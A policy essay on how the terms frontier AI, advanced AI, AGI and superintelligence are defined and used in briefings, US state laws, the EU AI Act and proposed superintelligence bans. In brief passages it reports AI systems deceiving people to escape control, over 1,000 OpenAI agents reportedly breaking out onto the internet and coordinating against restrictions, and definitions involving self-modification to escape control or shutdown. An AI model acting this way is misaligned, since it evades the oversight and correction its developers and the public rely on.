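# Choosing terms for policymakers: frontier AI, advanced AI, AGI and superintelligence

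## The terms available in 2023 and what each one covers

"Frontier AI", "advanced AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) and "superintelligence" are names for highly capable artificial intelligence systems, some already on the market and some that companies hope to build. People who want governments to regulate such systems have to choose among these names when they write a briefing or draft a bill. Writers often use the names interchangeably, but they cover different systems and carry different associations. The choice became pressing in 2023. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released late the year before, gained 100 million users in under two months (Fortune, 2023), and governments were soon discussing rules for the models behind it.

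An adviser who wants to talk to a legislator about the few systems that might help someone make a biological weapon needs a narrower term than "AI". Jonas Schuett points out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) that "AI" covers both programs that play games and programs that diagnose eye diseases, which carry very different risks.

### Label and legal definition

Besides a name, a law needs a legal definition to settle which systems it covers. Schuett, a legal scholar, distinguishes the term, as in "this regulation applies to AI", from its definition, as in "AI means...". Schuett derives six requirements for the definition from EU and US law. It should exclude systems that need no regulation and include all those that do. It should be precise enough to settle particular cases and plain enough for people without expert knowledge to understand. Officials should be able to apply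 it with the information they normally have, and it should remain usable as the technology advances.

None of the six concerns the label's appeal, and a law can use a label mostly for show. On Schuett's reading, the term "AI" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act was an "empty shell", presumably there for communications purposes, while annexes listing techniques and high-risk uses determined what the proposal covered.

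Matthijs Maas's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, makes the fullest argument that the choice of term matters, even if lawyers settle the definition later. Maas holds that a term brings analogies with it and directs attention to some features of a technology over others. One study in the review found that AI researchers tend to define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often define it by human-like performance, which the study suggested might tilt policymaking towards future threats. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) gave a similar example: what researchers call "machine learning" often becomes "AI" in policy documents, and readers then picture superhuman machines when the software is actually narrow and fallible.

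Maas's second reason is that courts in many jurisdictions read the words of a statute by their ordinary meaning, so a judge might not interpret "frontier AI" or "advanced AI" as specialists intend. Even when a statute defines the term, its ordinary meaning can still affect how the law is interpreted.

The third reason is that a term can fail to serve the purpose it was chosen for, which Maas calls "governance misspecification". In the 1990s, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still grew less and less effective. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a weapon that could travel through space without technically entering orbit. Both cases involve a bad definition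 more than a bad label, so they are rather weak evidence for preferring one word over another in a briefing, though they are good evidence for careful drafting.

### What each label covers

"Frontier AI" usually means the best models of the day, whatever they can do. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses it for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues uses it for highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Foundation models are models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Maas found a third definition, which sets a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, for example 10^26 operations.

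"Advanced AI" has no fixed threshold, so its meaning depends on the speaker. Maas's collection includes one definition that covers "highly capable and general purpose" systems, which could include products on sale in 2023, and another that covers only systems substantially more capable and dangerous than existing ones.

AGI and superintelligence are both defined by comparison with human ability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes its definition of AGI from the International AI Safety Report, which describes AI that has not yet been built and would do at least as well as people on all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than that. Fortune reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same distinction in 2023, with AGI only matching people and superintelligence surpassing them. Because the comparison is with people,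 a better model from a rival company doesn't change what either term covers.

Two other terms were in use. "General-purpose AI" means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at any level of skill, and it is also a category in the EU AI Act. Holden Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" in 2016 by its effect on the world, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra later quantified this as a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth.

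In 2023, people used these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, uses "Frontier AI" as another name for advanced AI. In the same passage, it treats AGI, human-level machine intelligence and artificial superintelligence as names for the same thing, AI that surpasses human performance, but prefers the term "godlike AI". Maas counted 101 definitions across 69 terms.

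### One model on two dates

An example shows how the terms differ. Suppose a company releases a model that is the most capable in the world at the time. It writes software, passes professional exams and can talk a novice through parts of a dangerous laboratory procedure, but it falls short of an expert at most office work. Two years later the model has not changed, but several companies sell better ones and anyone can download one about as good.

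| Label | On release | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI (best of the day) | Yes | No |
| Frontier AI (capable enough to be dangerous) | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced AI | Yes, if the speaker means the strongest current systems | Depends where the speaker now draws the line |
| General-purpose AI | Yes | Yes |
| AGI | No, on most definitions | No, on most definitions |
| Superintelligence | No | No |
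| Transformative AI | Too early to tell | Only if it has changed society on the scale of an industrial revolution |

The first row poses a problem for regulators, because the model drops out of the "frontier" while it can still help the novice with the laboratory procedure, and by then far more novices can get hold of it or its equals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same fact to argue for concentrating on the frontier, because today's best models give the state a "preview" of what many more people, some of them malicious, will soon have. That seems right if the law is meant to give early warning. But a law meant to control a particular capability needs a fixed threshold, which the relative sense of "frontier" does not provide.

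AGI and superintelligence have the opposite problem. Neither term covers this model on either date, even though the model is dangerous. But its exclusion from AGI is open to dispute. METR's *AGI*, a short survey of definitions from an organization that evaluates AI models, records that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale in 2023 on which ChatGPT already counted as "Emerging AGI".

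### Which label for which audience

*What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* (Guest, 2023) gives the most direct advice on choosing a term. Oliver Guest published the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people who work on catastrophic risk from AI post. The guide is for people who talk to non-specialists, especially those trying to improve government policy on AI risk. It covers six terms and does not pick one as best overall.

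Guest recommends "frontier AI" for discussions of the most advanced models at a given moment, which were the subject of much governance work at the time. The guide's example is GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, which would no longer count once a much more powerful successor appeared. Guest warns against focusing only on frontier models, because models behind the frontier could also become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and would have a larger and more varied set of users. Guest thought the word "frontier" was well received in Washington, at least among Democrats, and cited Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the proposed Endless Frontier Act. One person told Guest that it called to mind American expansion and colonialism. And because the large AI companies had adopted the word, an adviser who used it might seem friendlier to industry than intended.

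"Advanced AI" was Guest's default because it is neutral and free of jargon. But the adviser has to explain what counts as advanced, and whether the word will mean the same thing in a few years. Guest treated "powerful AI" as a more charged near-synonym, which might make listeners keener on safety measures or keener to race.

For systems that can do many kinds of task, Guest accepted either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". "General-purpose AI" has a lower threshold, since GPT-4 and a future AGI would both qualify, and it sounds less speculative. It is also less closely associated with OpenAI and with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned of catastrophe from AI for years.

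Guest put "transformative AI" and "superintelligence" last for non-specialist audiences. "Transformative AI" is jargon. Guest expected "superintelligence" to sound "weird or like sci-fi" to many people and to divide the audience, because AI ethics researchers, many of whom want attention on present harms, would object to a word so plainly about future systems. The word also carried associations from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Guest added that a system could be extremely dangerous without being much smarter than people, and that "superintelligence" draws attention away from that possibility.

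The guide is an experienced person's judgment, improved by comments from colleagues. Guest doesn't present it as more than that, and uses phrases like "I expect" and "my impression". The evidence that "frontier" appeals to Washington is a slogan and the title of a bill, neither of them about AI, and the evidence that it suggests colonialism comes from one person. Nobody showed legislators or their staff two versions of a briefing and compared the reactions. The judgment on "superintelligence" was a forecast of how listeners would react to the word, which some legislators later adopted themselves.

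The comments Guest reproduced from three people with long experience of AI governance are useful partly because they disagree. Ben Garfinkel used "advanced AI" for systems significantly more sophisticated than existing ones. A second commenter used it interchangeably with "frontier AI", for the best systems at a given time, and said "potential future AI systems" to exclude existing ones. A third liked "highly capable foundation model" because policy audiences had met "foundation model" in the debate over the EU AI Act. The first two were commenting on the same draft, yet they gave Guest's preferred default, "advanced AI", incompatible meanings. A legislator who heard the term from both would not know that they meant different systems.

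Perhaps the best argument for "advanced AI", also found in Garfinkel's comments, is that "advanced" comes in degrees. Garfinkel was wary of any language that suggests "a discrete and identifiable threshold" where the risk turns catastrophic, and gave AGI as the example. A legislator who hears "risks from AGI" may reasonably decide to wait until AGI arrives, whereas "risks from increasingly advanced AI systems" doesn't suggest a threshold to wait for.

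### Objections to "AGI"

Sutskever came to regret the term AGI, which his company, OpenAI, had done more than most to spread. In a remark that a reader posted under Guest's guide, he called it "a confusing term, because it emphasizes generality above all else". He said GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was already general, but OpenAI was not comfortable calling it AGI because the company also wanted human-level competence, which the name does not specify.

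Maas lists more than twenty definitions for AGI alone. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and METR also notes definitions based on $100 billion in profits or 10% world economic growth. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group the definitions by what they measure and find a fault in each group. Definitions based on economic impact describe the state of the world, so nobody can test a system against them in a laboratory before release. Definitions based on humanlike inner workings are difficult to apply because those workings are hard to observe. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to build systems that do well on the tests. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some well-known commentators called it AGI and others saw a marginal improvement, which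 casts doubt on the hope that people will know AGI when they see it.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a company's announcement of AGI would give policymakers nothing to act on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a similar view, though it presents AI as much more dangerous. It argues that AI ability is uneven, so a system could become a national security concern but not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes or drive a car. It treats "superintelligence" as a clearer term, meaning systems vastly more capable than people at virtually all tasks. Guest ranked the two terms the other way, but based on how the word sounds rather than what it refers to. Schuett thinks any definition of AGI's generality would probably be too vague for law, and suggests instead regulating abilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

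Some critics consider "AGI" a marketing term. Guest attributed this view to people in AI ethics, who saw the term as hype from the companies building it. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of Wired, wrote in the Taipei Times (2025) that talk of imminent AGI was at least partly designed to get investors to put billions into AI companies. He also pointed out that the leaders predicting AGI meant different things by it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had in mind work worthy of a Nobel Prize, while Elon Musk meant something smarter than the smartest human. The marketing criticism has some merit, but it proves less than it seems to. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) makes the same criticism of "AI" and wants policymakers to say "automated systems" instead, yet campaigners for AI regulation can't easily avoid "AI". The term "AGI" also has origins outside marketing. It appears in a 1997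 paper on international security, and in the 2000s some researchers adopted it to urge their field back to its original goal of broadly capable machines, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts.

Guest also worried that talking about AGI might encourage more people to try to build it, though the surge of attention after ChatGPT had probably made this less important.

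Lichfield concedes that calling something AGI makes people "sit up and listen". Maas offers a better reason to keep the word. Several leading companies say they intend to build AGI, and the public has an interest in deciding whether it wants them to, even if they are wrong about what they can achieve. Maas thinks the word can serve this purpose despite being vague, since "the environment" has no sharp boundary either and environmental policy still works. An adviser who avoids the word will find it harder to ask a legislator whether companies should be pursuing AGI.

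## How "frontier AI" became an official term, 2023 to 2026

In the second half of 2023, "frontier AI" went from a term in a research paper to the name of a British government taskforce and the subject of an international summit. By July 2026, three American states had written "frontier model" into law. The term still had two meanings, and the threshold in those laws will not match either of them for long.

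### The paper behind the official definition

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI by its danger, as foundation models that could threaten public safety. The British government later borrowed this definition. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, mounting unprecedented cyberattacks and deceiving people to escape their control. The paper uses the word "could" because many of the safeguards it proposes, such as risk assessments, have to start before anyone knows what a model can do.

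The definition leaves out narrow systems, even dangerous ones. When researchers used a drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules, it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would regulate such programs through more targeted rules, partly because it is easier to hold someone liable for building a dangerous tool on purpose.

The paper gives three reasons why broad models need their own rules. First, their abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance improves smoothly with more computation, but particular skills, such as answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to arrive suddenly (other researchers dispute this), and users keep finding new skills after release. Second, developers struggle to stop a released model from doing harm, because people find prompts that get around its safeguards. Third, models spread.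 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on several websites. Rules that apply only to particular uses, such as policing, would come too late for a model like that, so the paper argues for oversight during development as well.

Anderljung and colleagues explain in a footnote that they avoided the existing term "general-purpose AI" because the EU AI Act and other legislation used it in their own way. They also wanted a term for a narrower class of AI, whose capabilities are "relatively advanced and novel".

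### Most capable or most dangerous

In mid-2023 GPT-4 was at the frontier in the sense that it was among the best models available. But it didn't clearly meet the paper's definition, because Anderljung and colleagues thought no foundation model then in use appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

They knew about this problem but disagreed about the solution. Some preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, for example by training a model with more computation than any model already in use. A regulator could apply that test without first deciding whether a planned model will be dangerous, which is very hard. The paper's compromise was to assume that the next generation of leading models might be dangerous, and so to use "most capable" as a rough guide to "dangerous". That was reasonable in 2023, when even the leading models did not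 seem able to cause a catastrophe, but it becomes less reasonable once a dangerous model is no longer among the most capable.

### The Forum, the taskforce and Bletchley

Industry and government adopted different meanings. On 26 July 2023, about three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft launched the Frontier Model Forum to promote the safe development of frontier models. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the history of the phrase, quotes the companies' definition, which covers large models that exceed the capabilities of "the most advanced existing models". Read strictly, this definition excludes the most advanced model that already exists.

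The British government chose the definition based on danger. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed this the Frontier AI Taskforce, defining the new term as highly capable foundation models that could "severely threaten public safety and global security". The wording is almost identical to a July blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI by three people who co-wrote the paper. The paper had warned that its definition was too imprecise for regulation, but the taskforce didn't regulate anyone, so it could use an imprecise definition.

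The government then convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Its technology department published the agenda on 16 October and said the UK would "seek to reach a global consensus on the risks of Frontier AI". Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who was due to take part, objected that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", that OpenAI had coined the term, and that the risks under discussion were "mostly imaginary". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source of the claim about OpenAI. The first proper definition Ó hÉigeartaigh could find was in the July paper, which had a few OpenAI co-authors but was mostly by other people, and the phrase seemed to be older.

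Ó hÉigeartaigh was right that the phrase was older. Making Science Public searched a news database and found it in use from around 2018. In April 2018 CIO Magazine described China as leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning", and in 2019 Chinese academics used the phrase in articles on medicine and finance. A China Daily report from March 2018 is weaker evidence because it refers to "key and frontier AI-related science issues", where "frontier" may describe the issues rather than the AI. In all these cases "frontier" just means cutting-edge, with no suggestion of danger.

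The use of "frontier AI" for a class of dangerous models was new in 2023, and industry had a part in it. Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI among their affiliations, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Those three companies were among the four that founded the Forum later that month. OpenAI also published the paper on its website.

Stilgoe's main complaint, which doesn't depend on who coined the phrase, is that a summit about "frontier AI" has little reason to discuss policing, workers' rights or the climate. Stilgoe and others planned a fringe event on these and other subjects for the day before the summit. But the description "mostly imaginary" has not held up, at least for cyberattacks. By spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were restricting access to their latest models because the models were so effective at cyber offense and defense, according to Sexton (2026),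 in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for American lawmakers from the think tank Third Way.

### Favourable in Washington, close to industry

Guest's guide predicted that "frontier" would be well received in Washington but might make an adviser sound friendly to industry. Both predictions look roughly right.

Politicians who agree on little else about AI have accepted the word "frontier". Democratic governors in three states have signed laws that use it, and President Trump used it in an order that begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". Its pleasant associations may be part of the reason, though they are odd in a name for things that may need restraint. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the adjective includes "pioneering, innovative", and Making Science Public connects this meaning with the American mythology of the Wild West and space travel. Using the word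 doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. In 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which had "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models" in its title. A year later he signed SB 53, which also has "Frontier" in its title.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry practice. Stilgoe could fairly call this another case of industry setting the agenda. The law is still progress for someone who wants binding rules, because a large developer that stops publishing its framework now faces civil penalties.

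### How the laws define the class

The threshold of 10^26 operations in the American laws had already appeared in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which applied to "dual-use foundation models". Until the Commerce Department wrote a detailed definition, the order's reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested 10^26 that summer as an example of a possible threshold, and estimated that training on that scale would cost around $100 million or more. The first model on the market to reach it was Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

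*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains why compute thresholds appeal to drafters. Developers can estimate compute before training, officials can check it, and models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses danger in a separate definition of "catastrophic risk", the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

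New York adopted the same definition by amending its own law. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and in March 2026 she signed amendments to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Maldonado notes that the amendments removed a $100 million cost floor and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models that developers derive from larger ones. The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's compute and revenue thresholds.

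Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The act also requires yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same definition, which a bipartisan draft in the US House would put into federal law.

The EU AI Act calls its equivalent class "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier" models. Under Article 51, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, a model belongs to the class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent ones. According to the Official Journal text reproduced by DATUREX, the Act presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of the American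 figure. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones.

| Law or order | Name of the class | What puts a model in the class | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state office from 2028 |
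| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state agency from 2029 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The European Commission |
| US order of June 2026 | Covered frontier model | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | The director of the National Security Agency |

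The labels don't match the definitions very well. The EU Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, though its term "systemic risk" sounds like a test of danger. "Frontier" sounds like that kind of comparison, but the three states use a fixed number.

### What happens to a fixed number

If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and about 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A developer could then train a model with the same ability, and the same dangers, without coming under any of the three state laws. The EU presumption would still apply for about five more weeks, until the figure fell below 10^25. After that, the Commission would have to show that the model had high-impact capabilities, which might be difficult if much better models had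 appeared by then.

Companies also keep training larger models. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of models would then cover many, including some harmless ones. Dangerous models can also fall below it, for example if they are made by distillation or if they are reasoning models, which use much of their computation to answer questions after training.

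These two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. It has to rise as companies train larger models if "frontier" means the leading few, but fall, by two-thirds a year in the example, if "frontier" means models with a certain dangerous ability. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates so that the definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests a higher threshold. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that it might need to pass another law to deal with them.

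### Ways to keep the definition up to date

Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls according to a formula as newer models do better on standard tests, much as US law adjusts sums of money for inflation. An early version of SB 1047 instead covered models above 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. That would include the cheaper model in the example, because its ability hasn't changed. The bill's final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum cost of $100 million, so it covered fewer models.

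Legislators can also let an agency update the definition. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023), in *Defining "Frontier AI"*, point out that Congress has done this before. Under federal pesticide law, a "pest" includes any organism that the responsible official declares to be one. But federal rulemaking can be slow. It takes from six months to more than four years, and the Food and Drug Administration puts its own average at 3.5 years. If the computation needed for an ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 47 in 3.5 years. Minor updates might go faster, and Congress can shorten the procedure. Congress would also need to give the agency clear authority, because without it courts may reject the agency's claim to decide a question of great economic or political significance.

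In the three states, the agencies' regular reports only recommend changes to the definition. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules, but a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself.

Sexton and Maldonado both want a federal definition based on capabilities, with a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models. This would be closer to what legislators are worried about, but developers would lose some certainty because they can't test a planned model as they can calculate its compute. Under California's law, definitions should be simple, verifiable by outsiders and, if possible, usable by developers before training. A compute threshold meets all of these criteria better than a capability-based definition. The EU combines a compute threshold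 with a power for the Commission to add models below it, which seems the most durable arrangement now in force, provided that the Commission is willing to use that power.

Sexton also points out that laws about "frontier models" don't cover programs such as OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenClaw, which use AI models to operate computers but aren't models themselves. Better thresholds wouldn't solve this problem. "Frontier AI" or "advanced AI" could include such programs if the law defined the term that way.

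### The June 2026 order

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses "advanced" AI in its title but never defines it. The phrase appears mostly in general aims, such as preparing government computer systems for "advanced AI". The category that matters for developers is the "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency designates on the basis of classified tests of cyber capabilities. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize any licensing requirement.

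This definition is based on capabilities, as Sexton had recommended less than three weeks earlier, but it covers only the danger of hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was poor at hacking. A model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could qualify if it was excellent at hacking, and it would then be a "covered frontier model" under the federal definition but not a "frontier model" under California's. Outsiders can't check where the threshold lies, because the tests are secret. That would be a serious defect in a law with penalties, but it matters less while the scheme is voluntary.

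## The campaign to say "superintelligence" or "AGI" to legislators

Laws about "frontier models" let companies keep building more capable AI as long as they follow rules. Some campaigners want governments to ban one kind of AI, which they call "superintelligence". Guest ranked that word last for non-specialists in 2023, partly because it sounded like science fiction. By September 2026, the word was in the title of a bill in Congress.

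### Why some campaigners want a stronger word

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The statement began with the benefits AI tools might bring to health and prosperity, then noted that many leading companies said they aimed to build superintelligence.

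The contrast with tools matters because a ban on "advanced AI" could easily sound like a ban on ChatGPT. A poll of American adults in *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for this. Only 23% thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, yet a ban on new AI research was one of just three policies that more people called a bad idea than a good one. Many people seem to dislike the goal of superintelligence without wanting AI research to stop, though the poll did not compare a ban on superintelligence with a ban on "advanced AI".

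The same poll found that 44% of respondents did not know that leading labs were trying to build superintelligence. An adviser who says only "frontier AI" describes the labs' current systems and leaves out what they say they want to build.

Campaigners also think the milder labels hide the danger. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher associated with the campaign group ControlAI, discussed banning superintelligence outright in Modern CTO Podcast's *Episode 960*, on the grounds that nobody yet understands it. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, part of a proposed treaty, defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. "Advanced AI" doesn't convey that danger. But as Guest pointed out, "superintelligence" leaves out less capable systems that are also dangerous.

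### The argument for "AGI"

The best reason to use "AGI" may be that it names an earlier stage than "superintelligence". Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey for FLI, told respondents that many AI researchers think the step from "Expert-level" to "Superhuman" AI could take months or even weeks. If they are right, a ban that starts at superintelligence may start too late. "AGI" may also be a more accurate name for what the companies are doing. The survey said that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were working on Expert-level AI, but that only Meta and OpenAI had said they intend to build Superhuman AI.

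*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects to proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction, because regulation has to work before the harm occurs. It argues that nuclear treaties succeeded by banning concrete precursors, and calls for similarly precise thresholds for AI. AGI comes early enough to be a precursor, but the term has more than twenty definitions in circulation, so a drafter who used it would still have to specify a threshold.

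### What legislators did

American legislators were using "superintelligence" before FLI's statement. About three weeks earlier, on 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which defined "artificial superintelligence".

Their bill would require developers of "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to take part in a government testing program, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence. Officials would use the test results to advise Congress on whether superintelligence was likely to arise and how to prevent or manage it, possibly by nationalization. A developer that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. This seems a sensible way to use both labels, because a court could impose the fine without deciding whether anything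 was superintelligent.

Sanders took a different approach in March 2026 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data* describes a bill that would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. The halt would apply regardless of how capable the AI in those data centers is.

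At least some state legislators were also hearing "AGI" and "superintelligence" from their own staff as ordinary vocabulary. In July 2026, the North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) gave a committee a background paper that lists AGI and artificial superintelligence as the stages after today's narrow AI.

On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for Congress and for potential presidential candidates. The sponsors gave reasons for the bill other than the campaign. Their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), focuses on recent incidents, including one in which over 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves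 and coordinated to break the company's restrictions.

ControlAI briefs lawmakers in Britain, where it is just as hard to tell whether the word "superintelligence" helps. A lawmaker who supports a ban after a briefing has also heard an argument, some examples and a request, and perhaps some alarming news that week, so campaigners' accounts of these meetings cannot isolate the word's effect. To measure it, a campaign would have to give similar lawmakers the same briefing, with the term chosen at random for each lawmaker.

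### A ban that starts at "match"

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their proposal, classes a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers systems whose cognitive abilities "match or exceed" those of people in many different kinds of task, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

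The first part describes what people usually call AGI. Even Roll Call's news report on the bill, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), uses "superintelligence" only for AI beyond that level.

The sponsors have described their target in other ways. Sanders called it "an artificial mind smarter than any human" that could operate beyond our control, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar described AI too powerful for people to control or turn off in Grabien's interview clip *Dem Rep. Casar*. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave the first part of the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

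Suppose a system drafts contracts, writes software and interprets X-rays about as well as a competent professional. It isn't better than the best people at any of these tasks, can't modify itself, couldn't overthrow a government, and shuts down when told to.

| Source of the wording | What counts as superintelligence | Does it include this system? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, summary | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Yes |
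| Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, press release | Surpasses human intelligence | Probably not |
| Fortune, on the bill as unveiled | Exceeds human cognitive ability | Probably not |
| Axios, quoting Sanders | Smarter than any human and able to operate beyond our control | No |
| Grabien, quoting Casar | Too powerful to control or turn off | No |
| U.S. Senate, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Matches or exceeds people at most tasks, works alone for long stretches, and might modify itself to escape control | No |

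On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a new model, Astra. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If Brockman was right, the summary's wording, "match", would permanently ban a product that had just come out. "Exceeds" would probably not, though it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person, a trained professional or the best in the world.

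The bill's new Department of Artificial Intelligence might not be able to settle such questions later. Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision greatly weakened agencies' authority to interpret unclear definitions, so Congress has to get the definitions right in the text or clearly delegate the task of defining terms.

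A ban could reasonably start at systems that "match" humans, because a system as good as a human AI researcher might help build a much better one, and by the time a system clearly exceeds people it may be too late to enforce a ban. But that is an argument for banning AGI. Campaigners chose "superintelligence" partly to reassure people that the ban would not affect useful AI, and a definition that starts at human level removes much of that reassurance. A legislator who agreed to ban machines "smarter than any human" and later found the word "match" in the text would have some reason to feel misled.

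The second part of the definition is closer to what the label suggests, and to the proposed treaty. It also has the weakness criticized in the lawyer's post, because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government by letting it try. The treaty deals with this by presuming that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the treaty's limits is aiming at superintelligence, so inspectors only have to check the limits. Sanders and Casar instead added a list of warning signs.

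### Would the ban reach today's AI?

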